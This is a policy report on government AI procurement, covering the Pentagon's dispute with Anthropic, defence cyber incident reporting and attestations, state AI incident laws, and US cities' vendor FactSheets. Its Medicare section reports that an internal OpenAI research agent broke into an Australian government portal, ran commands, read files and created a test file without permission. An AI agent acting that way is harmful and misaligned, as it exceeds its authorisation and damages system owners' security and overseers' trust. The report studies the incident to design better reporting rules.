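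Anthropic restricts Claude by training it to decline some tasks, running safeguards that can intervene while people use the commercial version, and requiring customers to agree to a usage policy. The policy for defence work was looser than the commercial one. It allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon picks and attacks targets without a person deciding. Those two limits existed only in the policy. Anthropic could not see the department's prompts, or alter or shut down a model once the department had deployed it.

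In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing Claude's use on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department wanted every usage limit removed and a new term that allowed Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its limits but kept those on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought Claude could not yet handle autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address".

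On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services, the same term the department wanted from Anthropic.

### The ultimatum and the blacklist

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept the department's terms. If he refused, the department would declare Anthropic a supply chain risk and shut it out of government work, or it might use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing private industry in the national interest, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. These threats seem to conflict, since the first treats Anthropic as too dangerous to buy from and the second treats it as essential.

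Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth told his department to make the designation and announced that no firm doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Both men allowed up to six months to phase out Claude. The department depended on Claude, much as agencies had come to depend on Microsoft's GCC High.

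Civilian agencies acted within hours. GSA removed Claude from USAi, its shared AI service, and State Department staff received an internal message to "strip them out as a sub", meaning to remove Anthropic as a subcontractor too.

Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic, wrote the official justification afterwards, in a four-page risk memo dated 2 March. Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here" on a new contract.

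### How far each measure reached

A buyer who dislikes a supplier's terms normally buys from someone else, and a supplier can also decline to sell. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) treats the dispute with Anthropic as a return of the tensions over Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google left that programme after its employees protested, and the Pentagon found other suppliers. In 2026 the government turned to several measures that go beyond refusing to buy.

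| Measure | Basis | Who felt it |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing to buy | Freedom to choose suppliers | Anthropic, on that sale |
| "Any lawful use" term | Hegseth's January memo | Every firm selling AI services to the Pentagon |
| Exclusion under section 3252 | Defence procurement law from the 2011 defence act | Anthropic, as contractor or subcontractor on national security systems |
| Exclusion under section 4713 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 | Anthropic and any contractor using Claude in Pentagon work |
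| Order to all agencies | President's instruction | Anthropic's civilian government business |
| Ban on commercial activity | None, as the government later conceded | Any military contractor that dealt with Anthropic for any purpose |

Termination falls between the first two rows. It ends work already under way, and the agency responsible for American nuclear weapons issued Anthropic stop-work orders. A designation does more, because it also restricts use of the product in other companies' contracts. A firm that used Claude to write software for the Pentagon would have to find another model, even though it had no part in the dispute.

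Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, told customers that the designation covered only Claude's direct use in the department's contracts. Customers were less sure, and more than a hundred large ones contacted Anthropic about it. A partner working for the Food and Drug Administration, which does no weapons work, switched to a rival model. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. It made that estimate for a lawsuit, but the government did not rebut it.

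### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic had to sue in two places because Congress requires challenges under section 4713 to go directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic challenged everything else in a California district court.

In California, Judge Rita Lin (2026) suspended the measures on 26 March but left the department free to stop using Claude and switch suppliers. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, in breach of the First Amendment, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that the department had skipped legally required steps. Hegseth never explained which milder measures he had considered, and the risk assessment came from Michael, the negotiator, although the rules assign it to the under secretary for intelligence.

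The appeals court, by contrast, refused in April to suspend the section 4713 exclusion. It weighed what it called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering in military supply during a conflict. MeriTalk reported that this decision kept contractors from using Claude on defence contracts. On 25 September, in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), two of the three judges upheld the exclusion. They held that the department had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because of its views on AI regulation.

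The wording of the laws explains part of the difference. Section 3252 concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. Section 4713 covers "any person" who might do so or "otherwise manipulate" it, so it is easier to stretch to cover a supplier with firm views. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, even though Congress's own words point to different threats.

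The courts also read the same events differently. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The D.C. Circuit counted refusals to government users as evidence that Claude might not perform when the military needed it. The district court noted that the CDC had been using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. The D.C. Circuit also gave weight to a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms barred Claude's use in an overseas operation. In the California record, the dispute amounts to a question one unnamed executive asked another vendor, after which Amodei told the department he had no objection.

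The California findings on the technology seem the more solid of the two, since the government stopped defending its claim that Anthropic could reach into a deployed model and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. At the appeal hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That is true of every large language model, so it justifies singling out Anthropic only if the company's refusal of the contract term makes the difference. If it does, the Pentagon can threaten any AI developer that trains its model to decline some tasks and then refuses its contract terms. CCIA, a trade association that backed Anthropic in court, makes a related complaint in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the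 ruling widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought the court would probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending on 20 November. Until the court acts, the section 4713 exclusion keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's supply chain. Civilian agencies can buy it through GSA's expanded discount deal.

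### The same demand in civilian contracts

One week after the president's order, GSA published the first draft of its language-model clause. The draft included the short-lived ban on refusals based on a supplier's own policies and gave the government a licence to use an AI system for "any lawful Government purpose".

At least on paper, the draft dealt more directly with the product itself than the Pentagon's demand had. The Pentagon and Anthropic were arguing over a usage policy, which is a promise between the parties. A rule against refusals concerns how the model responds to requests, which depends on training and filters that the developer usually builds for all its customers.

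The CDC's trouble shows why an agency might want such a rule. A disease researcher has good reasons to ask questions that a developer would not want its model to answer for the public, and a model can't easily tell who is asking. Under the March draft, the CDC could have called each refusal a breach. Instead, Anthropic and its partners adjusted the service for that one agency and kept the safeguard in place for everyone else. A clause could require this approach by giving an agency the right to ask the supplier to relax a specific restriction for a specific use, and by setting a deadline for the supplier's answer.

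Recording government requests to weaken a model's guardrails would also help. GSA's final clause requires suppliers to report changes that weaken guardrails, but not whether a government customer asked for them. Sending a copy of each request to the agency's inspector general would take almost no effort.

### When a buyer wants fewer safeguards

Most arguments for using procurement to make AI safer rest on the assumption that the government wants more caution than the market supplies, which is often true. If a model gives people false benefit rules, for example, the agency gets the complaints, so it has a reason to pay for testing.

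The incentives change when the harm falls on people the buyer doesn't answer to, or when the safeguard stops the buyer from doing something it wants to do. A surveillance agency gains from a model that will sort through anyone's messages, and the people whose messages it sorts may never find out. Strong central purchasing controls make this worse because they let one official remove the same safeguard from hundreds of contracts. Anthropic had agreed to give up most of its limits during ordinary negotiations, so the Pentagon got most of what it wanted without a court victory. Hegseth told Amodei that the department had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break.

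Some safeguards are not worth keeping, since a model that refuses legitimate work is a worse product and a supplier can be wrong about the risks. But procurement controls can be used just as effectively against good safeguards as against bad ones.

### The government's case and the company's

The government's argument is about who should hold authority. Hegseth wrote that the commander-in-chief and the American people should decide the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's board. The government also has a practical objection. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in a December meeting that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to a red line. No commander would accept that in the middle of an operation. And if each supplier set its own limits, officers would have to remember which model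 they were using to know what they could ask it to do.

Amodei accepted that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. He argued that a manufacturer knows where its product fails and may decline to sell it for a use it considers unsafe. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier, whose model it could then have used for any lawful purpose.

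That offer largely answers the charge that Anthropic was seeking a veto, since the department could escape the company's limits by changing supplier. It is less convincing if every leading developer adopts the same limits, or if switching takes six months in wartime. Anthropic's argument is stronger on autonomous weapons than on surveillance. The company has real knowledge of how reliably Claude identifies a target, which is an engineering question, though the department can run its own tests. It has no special standing to decide how much surveillance a democracy should allow, because that is a political question.

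The government's position also has a weakness. "Any lawful use" rules out only what the law already prohibits, and in secret programmes the executive's own lawyers mostly decide what the law permits. Congress had not approved the term. Hegseth imposed it by memo, and a later secretary could withdraw it the same way.

### Contracts as a substitute for public rules

Jessica Tillipman's objection that "regulation by contract" binds only the parties applies here, because Anthropic's limits did not protect anyone from surveillance carried out with another company's model. The dispute also shows other weaknesses of this approach. A chief executive and an under secretary bargained over mass surveillance by private email, and outsiders learned the details from leaks and then from a lawsuit. The people with the most at stake took no part in the negotiations and had no right to enforce the result.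 Even if the department had signed, Anthropic could not have checked whether it was complying.

The usual reply is that public rules are slow and may never come. GSA took just over seven months to turn a first draft into a binding clause, and the formal regulation is still to come. Legislation could take years, and agencies will keep using models that improve every few months in the meantime. If Amodei is right that surveillance law has not caught up with AI, deleting the contract term without passing a statute leaves no limit in place.

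Contract terms work well for testing, documentation and notices of model changes, because buyer and supplier both gain from workable terms and can easily rewrite a clause that turns out badly. They work poorly for limits on what the government itself may do. Such a limit depends on a supplier's willingness to lose the sale, and the government can pick another supplier or, as in this case, penalise the one that refuses. A statute requiring a human decision before a weapon fires, or a warrant before AI searches Americans' records, would apply whichever model an agency bought. It would also meet Hegseth's demand that elected officials set the terms.

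## Incident reports and security attestations in federal contracts

US defence contractors have worked for years under contract terms much like those that governments now want for AI. They must report computer break-ins quickly and vouch for their own security. Auditors have found that many of the reports came late and that some firms vouched for security they didn't have.

### What the defence clause requires

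The main rule is DFARS 252.204-7012, a contract clause in the Pentagon's supplement to the federal purchasing rules. The current version, *Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* (2024), protects sensitive but unclassified information, such as engineering drawings for a missile part.

The clause defines a cyber incident as actions taken through computer networks that result in a compromise, or in "an actual or potentially adverse effect" on a system or the information in it. A failed attack can therefore count. A compromise includes disclosure to unauthorised people, even by accident. A contractor must report an incident only if it affects a system that handles the protected information, the information itself, or support that the government has designated as critical to moving or sustaining its forces.

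Suppose a firm that machines missile parts discovers at 9 a.m. on a Monday that an intruder has been using an engineer's password. It must then:

1. Search its network for evidence of what the intruder reached, including the computers, accounts and data involved.
2. Report to the Pentagon through a dedicated website within 72 hours of the discovery, so by 9 a.m. on Thursday.
3. Send any malicious software it isolates to the Pentagon's Cyber Crime Center.
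4. Keep copies of the affected systems, along with its network monitoring data, for at least 90 days after the report.
5. Give investigators further information or equipment if they ask for it.

The firm must also copy the clause, unaltered, into any subcontract that involves the protected information or critical support. A subcontractor that suffers a break-in reports straight to the Pentagon and gives the main contractor only the report number. This is a better design than relying on the main contractor to pass on the news, since it may be reluctant to do so if it worries about its standing with the customer.

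A firm might also fear that a report will be used against it. The clause requires the government to protect information that identifies the contractor, and under the Pentagon's purchasing rules a report is not, on its own, evidence of inadequate security.

### Late and incomplete reports

DoD OIG, the Pentagon's internal watchdog, counted 248 incidents reported by 126 contractors between March 2015 and June 2018. That is very few, given that the Pentagon has since estimated that around 80,000 firms will need the certification level meant for companies that hold this kind of information. Foreign intelligence services have strong reasons to attack such firms, so most break-ins probably went undetected or unreported. Contractors have 72 hours to report an incident after they discover it, so a firm that doesn't look for intruders may never find one to report.

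Reporting later increased. GAO's *DOD Cybersecurity*, a November 2022 audit, found that contractors had submitted more than 1,500 mandatory reports from 2015 through 2021. They also sent 4,371 voluntary reports about activity below the mandatory threshold, so they were willing to share at least some information that they didn't have to.

GAO then estimated how good the mandatory reports were, with a margin of error of up to eight percentage points.

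| Mandatory reports, 2015 to 2021 | Estimated share |
|---|---|
| Arrived more than four days after discovery | 51% |
| Arrived more than 20 days after discovery | 20% |
| Did not know whether the attack had succeeded | 55% |
| Did not know whether protected information was affected | 21% |
| Gave no clear answer on which military programmes were involved | 20% |

GAO used four days instead of three because its data did not show the hour of discovery, so the figure slightly flatters the contractors.

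Officials at the Cyber Crime Center told GAO that it was unrealistic to expect a firm to have all the required information within three days, and that a complete report generally mattered more than a fast one. Company representatives thought three days was reasonable for a first report with limited detail. A short early notice followed by a full report could satisfy both groups. But the clause sets no deadline for a second report, and GAO estimated that only 11% of the reports included a follow-up. Analysts who asked companies for missing details sometimes got no reply.

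The Pentagon also failed to report its own incidents properly. GAO identified 30 intrusions or similar attacks on military networks that should have been reported to commanders, and found that the responsible units had not written a report for 29 of them. Other units, which monitor connections between contractors and military networks, did not share their reports with the Cyber Crime Center, whose officials didn't know the reports existed.

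### From self-scoring to certification

The defence clause also requires contractors to meet a federal security standard with 110 requirements, and gave them until the end of 2017 to comply. For several years the Pentagon mostly relied on their own assurances that they had. From late 2020 it required many contractors to score themselves on a scale from −203 to 110 and post the result in a government database. But DoD OIG's *Audit of the Protection of Military Research Information and Technologies* pointed out that the rule requiring buyers to verify compliance applied only to contracts awarded or extended after 30 November 2020.

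One firm's scores show how wrong a self-assessment can be. According to the Justice Department, the defence contractor MORSECORP gave itself a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022, a consultant the firm had hired told it the correct score was −142. MORSECORP did not correct its score in the database until June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed the firm.

It is hard to say how common such gaps are. DoD OIG did not use statistical sampling to choose the 26 contractors in its 2019 audit, so the findings cannot be generalized to the whole industry. Still, the pattern across audits is discouraging. DoD OIG carried out five between 2018 and 2023, according to JD Supra, and its *Common Cybersecurity Weaknesses Related to the Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information* (2023) listed 24 recommendations that were still open. One of the most common weaknesses was failure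 to enforce multifactor authentication, a well-known measure that requires a second proof of identity besides a password and that an inspector can check in minutes.

The Pentagon's answer is the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which makes a contractor's security status a condition of winning work.

| Level | What the firm holds | Requirements | Who assesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic contract information | 15 | The firm itself, every year |
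| 2 | Sensitive unclassified information | 110 | Usually an accredited outside assessor, every three years; in some cases the firm |
| 3 | The same, for the most critical programmes | 110, plus 24 more | Government assessors, every three years |

At every level, a senior official must also affirm each year that the firm still complies. At level 2, a firm can win work with a conditional pass if it scores at least 80% of the points and already meets the most important requirements. It then has 180 days to fix what is missing.

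The Pentagon began writing CMMC into contracts on 10 November 2025, starting mostly with self-assessments. It scheduled outside certification to start at level 2 on 10 November 2026 and at level 3 a year later, with full coverage in November 2028. In February 2026, according to MSLaw's *DoD Reorganizes Cybersecurity Clauses in Follow up to FAR ‘Overhaul’*, it deleted the separate clause on self-assessment scores, leaving that subject to CMMC, and kept the 72-hour reporting duty unchanged. It made the change by class deviation, the same shortcut GSA used for its language-model clause, and the law firm expects formal rulemaking to take a few years.

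The Pentagon estimated that a three-year cycle of outside certification at CMMC level 2 would cost a small firm about $105,000, compared with about $37,000 for a self-assessment. Neither figure includes the cost of meeting the requirements, which the firm already had to do. For a small firm that earns $500,000 a year from defence work, outside certification would cost about 7% of that income over the three years. Some firms will decide the certificate isn't worth the cost. The supplier also chooses and pays its assessor, as in FedRAMP, which creates the same conflict of interest.

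A certificate about passwords and access rules can reasonably last three years, but that is too long for one about a particular version of a language model. An AI certificate would work better if it covered the supplier's testing process, so that it stayed valid for new model versions but became void if the supplier skipped the tests.

### The software attestation and its withdrawal

The civilian side of government tried a cheaper approach. After Russian hackers got into several federal agencies by slipping malicious code into an update of SolarWinds' network software, President Biden signed a cybersecurity order in May 2021. In September 2022, an OMB rule limited agencies to software whose producers had attested that they followed secure development practices.

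The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian federal networks, published the form in March 2024. The chief executive, or someone else with authority to bind the company, had to sign it. The signer confirmed that the company built its software in secure environments, made a good-faith effort to use trustworthy sources of code, kept records of where the code came from, and used automated tools to look for vulnerabilities. A company that couldn't confirm a practice could give the agency buying its software a plan for fixing the gap, and that agency could ask OMB for more time. Instead of signing, a company could submit an assessment from an accredited outside firm.

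Agencies could accept a supplier's signed attestation form without anyone inspecting anything. In January 2025, days before leaving office, President Biden ordered changes that would have required suppliers to send evidence with their attestations and CISA to check a selection of them. President Trump cancelled those requirements in June 2025. On 23 January 2026, OMB also withdrew the general attestation requirement, saying it was burdensome and put paperwork ahead of security. Agencies may still ask for the form.

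OMB's criticism is partly justified. A signed form gives the buyer little information if nearly every supplier signs the same one, and suppliers had strong reasons to sign. But the government dropped the checks before trying them, so the episode provides little evidence of how an attestation with spot checks would perform. The withdrawal came less than two years after the form was published, and AI rules that rest on a memo could be withdrawn as quickly. Suppliers have little reason to spend money complying with a rule they expect to disappear.

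### What a false statement can cost

The False Claims Act is the main reason for contractors to tell the truth where nobody inspects. A firm that knowingly submits a false claim for government money is liable for three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth, so a firm can't avoid liability by declining to check. Insiders can sue on the government's behalf and usually keep between 15% and 30% of the money recovered. These lawsuits help enforce security requirements and would help enforce AI safety requirements, because employees know which tests the firm skipped.

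The Justice Department launched an initiative in 2021 to use the law against false cybersecurity promises. MORSECORP agreed in March 2025 to pay $4.6 million. In September 2025 the Georgia Tech Research Corporation agreed to pay $875,000 over allegations that included a security score of 98 for a computing environment that didn't match any real system handling the protected information. Settlements like this resolve allegations without a trial. The AI equivalent of the Georgia Tech allegation would be a supplier handing over good test results for a version of the model that the agency isn't using.

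Individuals can face criminal charges too. In December 2025 federal prosecutors charged a former product manager with wire fraud, major government fraud and obstructing a federal audit over a cloud platform that Accenture's federal business sold to agencies. The indictment alleges that she misrepresented the platform's security to the government and hid weaknesses from the assessors testing it for FedRAMP High authorisation. The indictment did not name the company, but Accenture said it had reported the matter to the government after an internal review. These are accusations, but they describe how even a conscientious assessor might be misled, since an assessor sees the system that the supplier chooses to show.

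The False Claims Act covers a false statement only if it is material, meaning that it would tend to influence the decision to pay. The Supreme Court held in 2016 that if the government keeps paying a supplier it knows has broken a requirement, that is strong evidence that the requirement isn't material. OMB tells agencies to label its language-model terms as material, but under the same ruling the label isn't decisive. An agency that accepts a chatbot with half its test documents missing and keeps paying weakens any later case under the Act.

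An attestation must also be specific enough to disprove. "We use reasonable efforts to make the model accurate" is very hard to disprove, whereas "We ran these 300 requests on this version on 3 March, and it gave harmful answers to four" is easy to disprove if it's untrue. Much of GSA's language-model clause requires only reasonable or best efforts, so attestations under it will give prosecutors and whistleblowers little basis for a case unless agencies ask for specific facts.

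### An agent in Australia's Medicare portal

In June 2026 an AI agent made by OpenAI broke into a website run by Services Australia, the agency that administers Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI's researchers had asked the agent to look into public spending on medicines (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). It was an internal agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructed the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament.

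| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent tries and fails to get non-public data from another health agency, then breaks into the Medicare statistics portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach after reviewing billions of past agent runs |
| 10 September, 2.42 a.m. | OpenAI emails a Services Australia address meant for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September, 2.12 p.m. | Staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox |
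| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the weakness |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator have been told |
| 24 September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, makes it public |

The agent had found a way to run commands on the server through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or personal information. Albanese later called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

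PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found OpenAI's disclosure inadequate in both timing and method. It also faulted the government, whose procedures for malicious cyberattacks were not designed to identify a novel incident of this kind.

### Whether any purchasing clause would have applied

Probably none of the clauses in use would have forced OpenAI to report the breach. GSA's clause, which requires notice of material violations within 72 hours, covers language models that the US government is buying. The same wording in an Australian contract for ChatGPT wouldn't have helped, because the agent was doing OpenAI's own research and was not a product sold to the Australian government.

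The defence clause comes closer to covering this case, because the agent's actions fit its definition of a cyber incident almost exactly. But the clause requires a report only from a contractor whose own systems are affected, and here the contractor would have been the intruder. An outside firm running the portal under such a clause would have had to report the breach within 72 hours of discovering it, and it would have learned of the breach from OpenAI's email. FedRAMP's reporting and monitoring rules have the same gap, because they apply to a supplier's certified service.

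A government could write a wider clause requiring suppliers, as a condition of selling it any product, to report within 72 hours whenever one of their AI systems, including internal ones, enters a government computer without permission. Under that rule, OpenAI would have had to report by about 15 August at the latest, 26 days before it did. The clause would not have shortened the 54 days between the breach and OpenAI's record of it.

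It would also have no power over a developer that sells nothing to the government. And a government that depends on a supplier's model might hesitate to punish the supplier, as FedRAMP hesitated with Microsoft. According to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*, the agency's plans noted that it had no legal power to make outside organisations share information when a breach exposed identifiers such as Medicare numbers. It therefore had to depend on their goodwill.

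Australia has chosen to act through legislation. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported in November that the government would create an AI safety regulator able to impose significant penalties on firms that fail to notify it rapidly of cybersecurity incidents. Ministers also accepted a recommendation to consider making it a crime for a company not to take reasonable steps to stop its model from causing harm. The AI safety bill is not due in parliament until 2027.

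### Fifteen days in California, 72 hours in New York

Two US states have incident reporting laws for the largest AI developers. California's, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering it, or to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and allows 72 hours.

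New York's shorter deadline may lead to late and incomplete reports. Under a similar deadline, half of defence contractors' reports were late, and many of those submitted left important facts blank. California's 15-day deadline should produce fuller reports, but that is a long time to leave officials uninformed if an agent is still running. New York could get both early notice and full reports by accepting a few lines within 72 hours and requiring the details a month later.

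For the Medicare breach, the definition of a reportable incident matters more than the reporting deadline. California's law covers four kinds of event: theft of or tampering with a model's weights that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. An agent that reads configuration files on a statistics website seems to fall outside all four. New York's final text largely follows California's approach. Under both laws, reports go to state officials, so the owner of the hacked computer might not be told even about a reportable incident.

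### Defining an AI incident

A security breach has a recognisable trigger, unauthorised access, but in more than half the defence reports it was unclear whether the attack had worked. It is harder to decide when a model's harmful answers count as an incident, because every model gives some wrong answers and a single one may do no damage.

If a benefits agency's voice assistant handled 10,000 calls a day and gave wrong information on 1% of them, a contract that made every wrong answer an incident would require the supplier to file 36,500 reports a year. That is about 24 times as many as the American defence industry submitted from 2015 through 2021, and nobody would read them all. If the contract covered only "serious" failures without defining the word, the supplier would decide which failures counted.

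A workable clause could require a report whenever a wrong answer costs a claimant money or makes them miss a legal deadline, however rare such cases are, and also whenever errors rise above an agreed level. Suppose the agency checks a random 500 calls each week and treats ten or more errors as an incident. At the usual 1% error rate, it would expect five errors a week, and chance alone would produce ten or more once or twice a year, which is a tolerable number of false alarms. If the error rate doubled, the checks would usually reveal it within a couple of weeks.

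Agents need a different test, because the harm lies in what they do. It would be better to define an incident as an agent accessing a system without its owner's permission than as an agent going beyond its instructions. In the Medicare case, the researchers asked for information about medicine spending, and breaking into a server was one way to get some, so it is arguable whether the agent went beyond its instructions. But Services Australia had not allowed the access, and the agent's instructions could not authorize it.

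The owner's permission is less useful for identifying incidents when the agent works inside the agency. An agent with full access to case files might be asked to summarise 40 of them and close them instead. A rule about unauthorised access would not cover this, because the agent had permission to open and edit the files. The agency would need to list in the contract which actions the agent may take without a person's approval, and treat any other action taken without approval as an incident. Writing the list before launch would also make the agency think about what it was handing over to the agent.

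Reporting rules should cover some failed attempts too. The agent had failed at one health agency before it turned to Medicare, and a warning then would have described the same behaviour. The words "potentially adverse effect" in the defence clause cover some failures. An AI clause could cover any attempt to get round a login or other access control, but not a mistyped web address.

Suppliers can delay a reporting deadline that starts at discovery by not looking for incidents, so the clause should also require them to search their agents' logs at fixed intervals. With monthly searches and a 72-hour notice period, Australia would have learned of the breach by about 22 July, seven weeks before OpenAI told it. Searching billions of runs is a large job, but OpenAI has done it once, and software can do most of it.

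Contractors also need a designated place to send incident reports. OpenAI's email sat for almost 36 hours in an inbox for public tip-offs, and took nine days to reach the officials who coordinate national cyber incidents. Every defence contractor subject to the 72-hour reporting clause uses the same website and answers a fixed set of questions. A government could set up a similar channel for AI before it settles any of the harder definitions.

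## How US cities buy AI and question vendors

No national body approves US cities' AI purchases, authorises products for them or sets their contract terms. Each city buys AI under the same rules it uses to buy school buses and office computers, and its own staff decide whether to ask vendors about AI and what to ask. Cities therefore show how much buyers can achieve when they write their own questions and no higher authority can block a purchase.

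### Purchases that skipped the tender

Johnson, Silva and colleagues interviewed 19 employees of seven cities between December 2023 and June 2024 for *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2025). Most interviewees worked in IT or innovation departments. All seven cities already used AI, and five could not build their own. The researchers found the cities through personal contacts, and most were large, so the typical American city is probably less prepared than these.

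In a full tender, officials can raise AI in the written questions, the scoring and the contract negotiation. The interviewees described four common routes that skip some or all of these steps.

| Route | What the city skips |
|---|---|
| Purchase below the threshold | The tender and the negotiation. Staff can pay with a government card and accept the vendor's terms |
| Free or donated tool | Often the procurement department altogether |
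| Contract borrowed from another government | The tender, and often any change to the terms |
| AI feature added to a product the city already has | Everything, because there is no new purchase |

Johnson and colleagues concluded that most AI reaches cities by routes like these. They relied on what employees told them and did not count purchases, and the employees' knowledge was incomplete. One employee said their city had never bought anything related to AI, but others in the same city said it had.

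A procurement director explained that cost thresholds are meant to sort projects by risk. Price is a poor measure of risk for AI, as it was in Britain. One city ran a generative AI pilot for $5. In another, an employee used a free transcription tool that could have passed residents' information to the vendor, which might then have trained its models on it. The researchers also cite a much more serious case, in which the data company Palantir donated its predictive policing software to New Orleans.

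Three of the seven cities had set up a separate AI review, run by IT staff, which could cover free and cheap tools as well as large contracts. The review only worked if employees had to use it. In one city, departments such as the police could buy technology without consulting IT, and IT staff often learned of small purchases afterwards. Another city had built the review into its online purchasing system, and an analyst there was much more confident of catching AI. Some reviewers could only advise, and purchases went ahead even when the vendor had failed to meet the city's standards.

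AI added through a software update is the hardest to review. Six interviewees described trouble switching off new AI features in software their city depended on.

### Shared contracts since 2024

Later evidence suggests that it has become easier for agencies to reuse existing contracts. In February 2025 the GovAI Coalition, a network of public agencies, launched a hub for AI contracts with the procurement company Pavilion (Andrews 2025, *GovAI Coalition and Pavilion introduce AI contract hub*). Pavilion's *GovAI Coalition Contract Hub* offers agencies existing contracts to copy or join. That July, TXShare, the purchasing programme of a Texas regional council, announced AI contracts that cover more than 70 uses and that governments across the country could adopt without a new tender.

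Renewals also remain a gap. In June 2026 the Federation of American Scientists still recommended that states make vendor fact sheets a condition of both new contracts and renewals, which suggests that few had done so. There is less evidence on small purchases and free tools, and repeating the 2024 interviews would be the best way to find out whether cities have closed those gaps.

### The GovAI Coalition and its FactSheet

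The GovAI Coalition began after San José asked companies in 2023 for more information about privacy and how their products used data, and the companies were reluctant to give it. Staff at other agencies had the same trouble, and about 50 agencies met that November (GovAI Coalition, *Government AI Coalition*). By April 2026 the coalition had more than 3,000 members from over 900 agencies, and San José's council had voted to turn it into an independent non-profit (Andrews, 2026, *San Jose moves GovAI coalition into non-profit model*). Agencies join by filling in a registration form.

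The GovAI Coalition's best-known product is its *FactSheet for AI Systems*, a form with 23 open questions that vendors answer about their own systems. Vendors also write the model cards that federal agencies must request, whereas in Britain government departments write the algorithm records. On the FactSheet, vendors state what data they used for training and testing, how well the system performs, what biases it has and when it performs badly. They also explain whether customers can stay on an old version after an update and how an agency can report a fault. No question covers past incidents.

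A companion contract template requires the vendor to have an incident response plan, fix incidents, and give the government a way to monitor and audit performance. Most of the interviewed cities planned to take the parts they liked from these documents. Other governments, including Sacramento County and the District of Columbia, have adopted the form under their own names. But a city that buys a $20 subscription with a card accepts the vendor's terms, so neither document applies unless city staff ask for it.

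### What vendors wrote on the form

In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) examined 39 FactSheets that vendors had completed by October 2025 and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies. Two researchers independently scored each FactSheet from 1 (little or no relevant information) to 3 (specific information), using a rubric from the Center for Democracy & Technology, and then settled their disagreements. They scored how much the vendors disclosed but did not check whether it was true.

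Vendors did best at explaining what their products were for, with 16 of the 39 forms getting the top score. On training data, 22 forms got the lowest score. One vendor wrote only that it had used "tens of thousands of images". Another said its data came from "diverse, open-source datasets curated from the Internet", which could describe almost any language model.

The forms were worse on performance, and none got the top score. Twenty-one reported no results, and 18 of those named a measure, such as accuracy, without giving a number. One vendor claimed "90% response accuracy based on internal testing" but did not describe the test. No vendor reported results on a public dataset, so an official comparing two forms could not tell which product was better.

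Several vendors answered the questions with advertising, promising to "revolutionize government operations" or provide "tireless" support. Asked about performance, one said its product cut report-writing time by 70% to 90%. That is useful to a buyer, but it doesn't show how many mistakes the reports contain. Many vendors responded to governance questions with blanks, broken links or statements that the work was still in progress.

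The coalition partly invited this by putting completed forms in a searchable public registry, where a small firm might find its first customer. Vendors also worried that competitors could get their methods through public records requests. Many build on another company's model, so they can't describe training data they have never seen.

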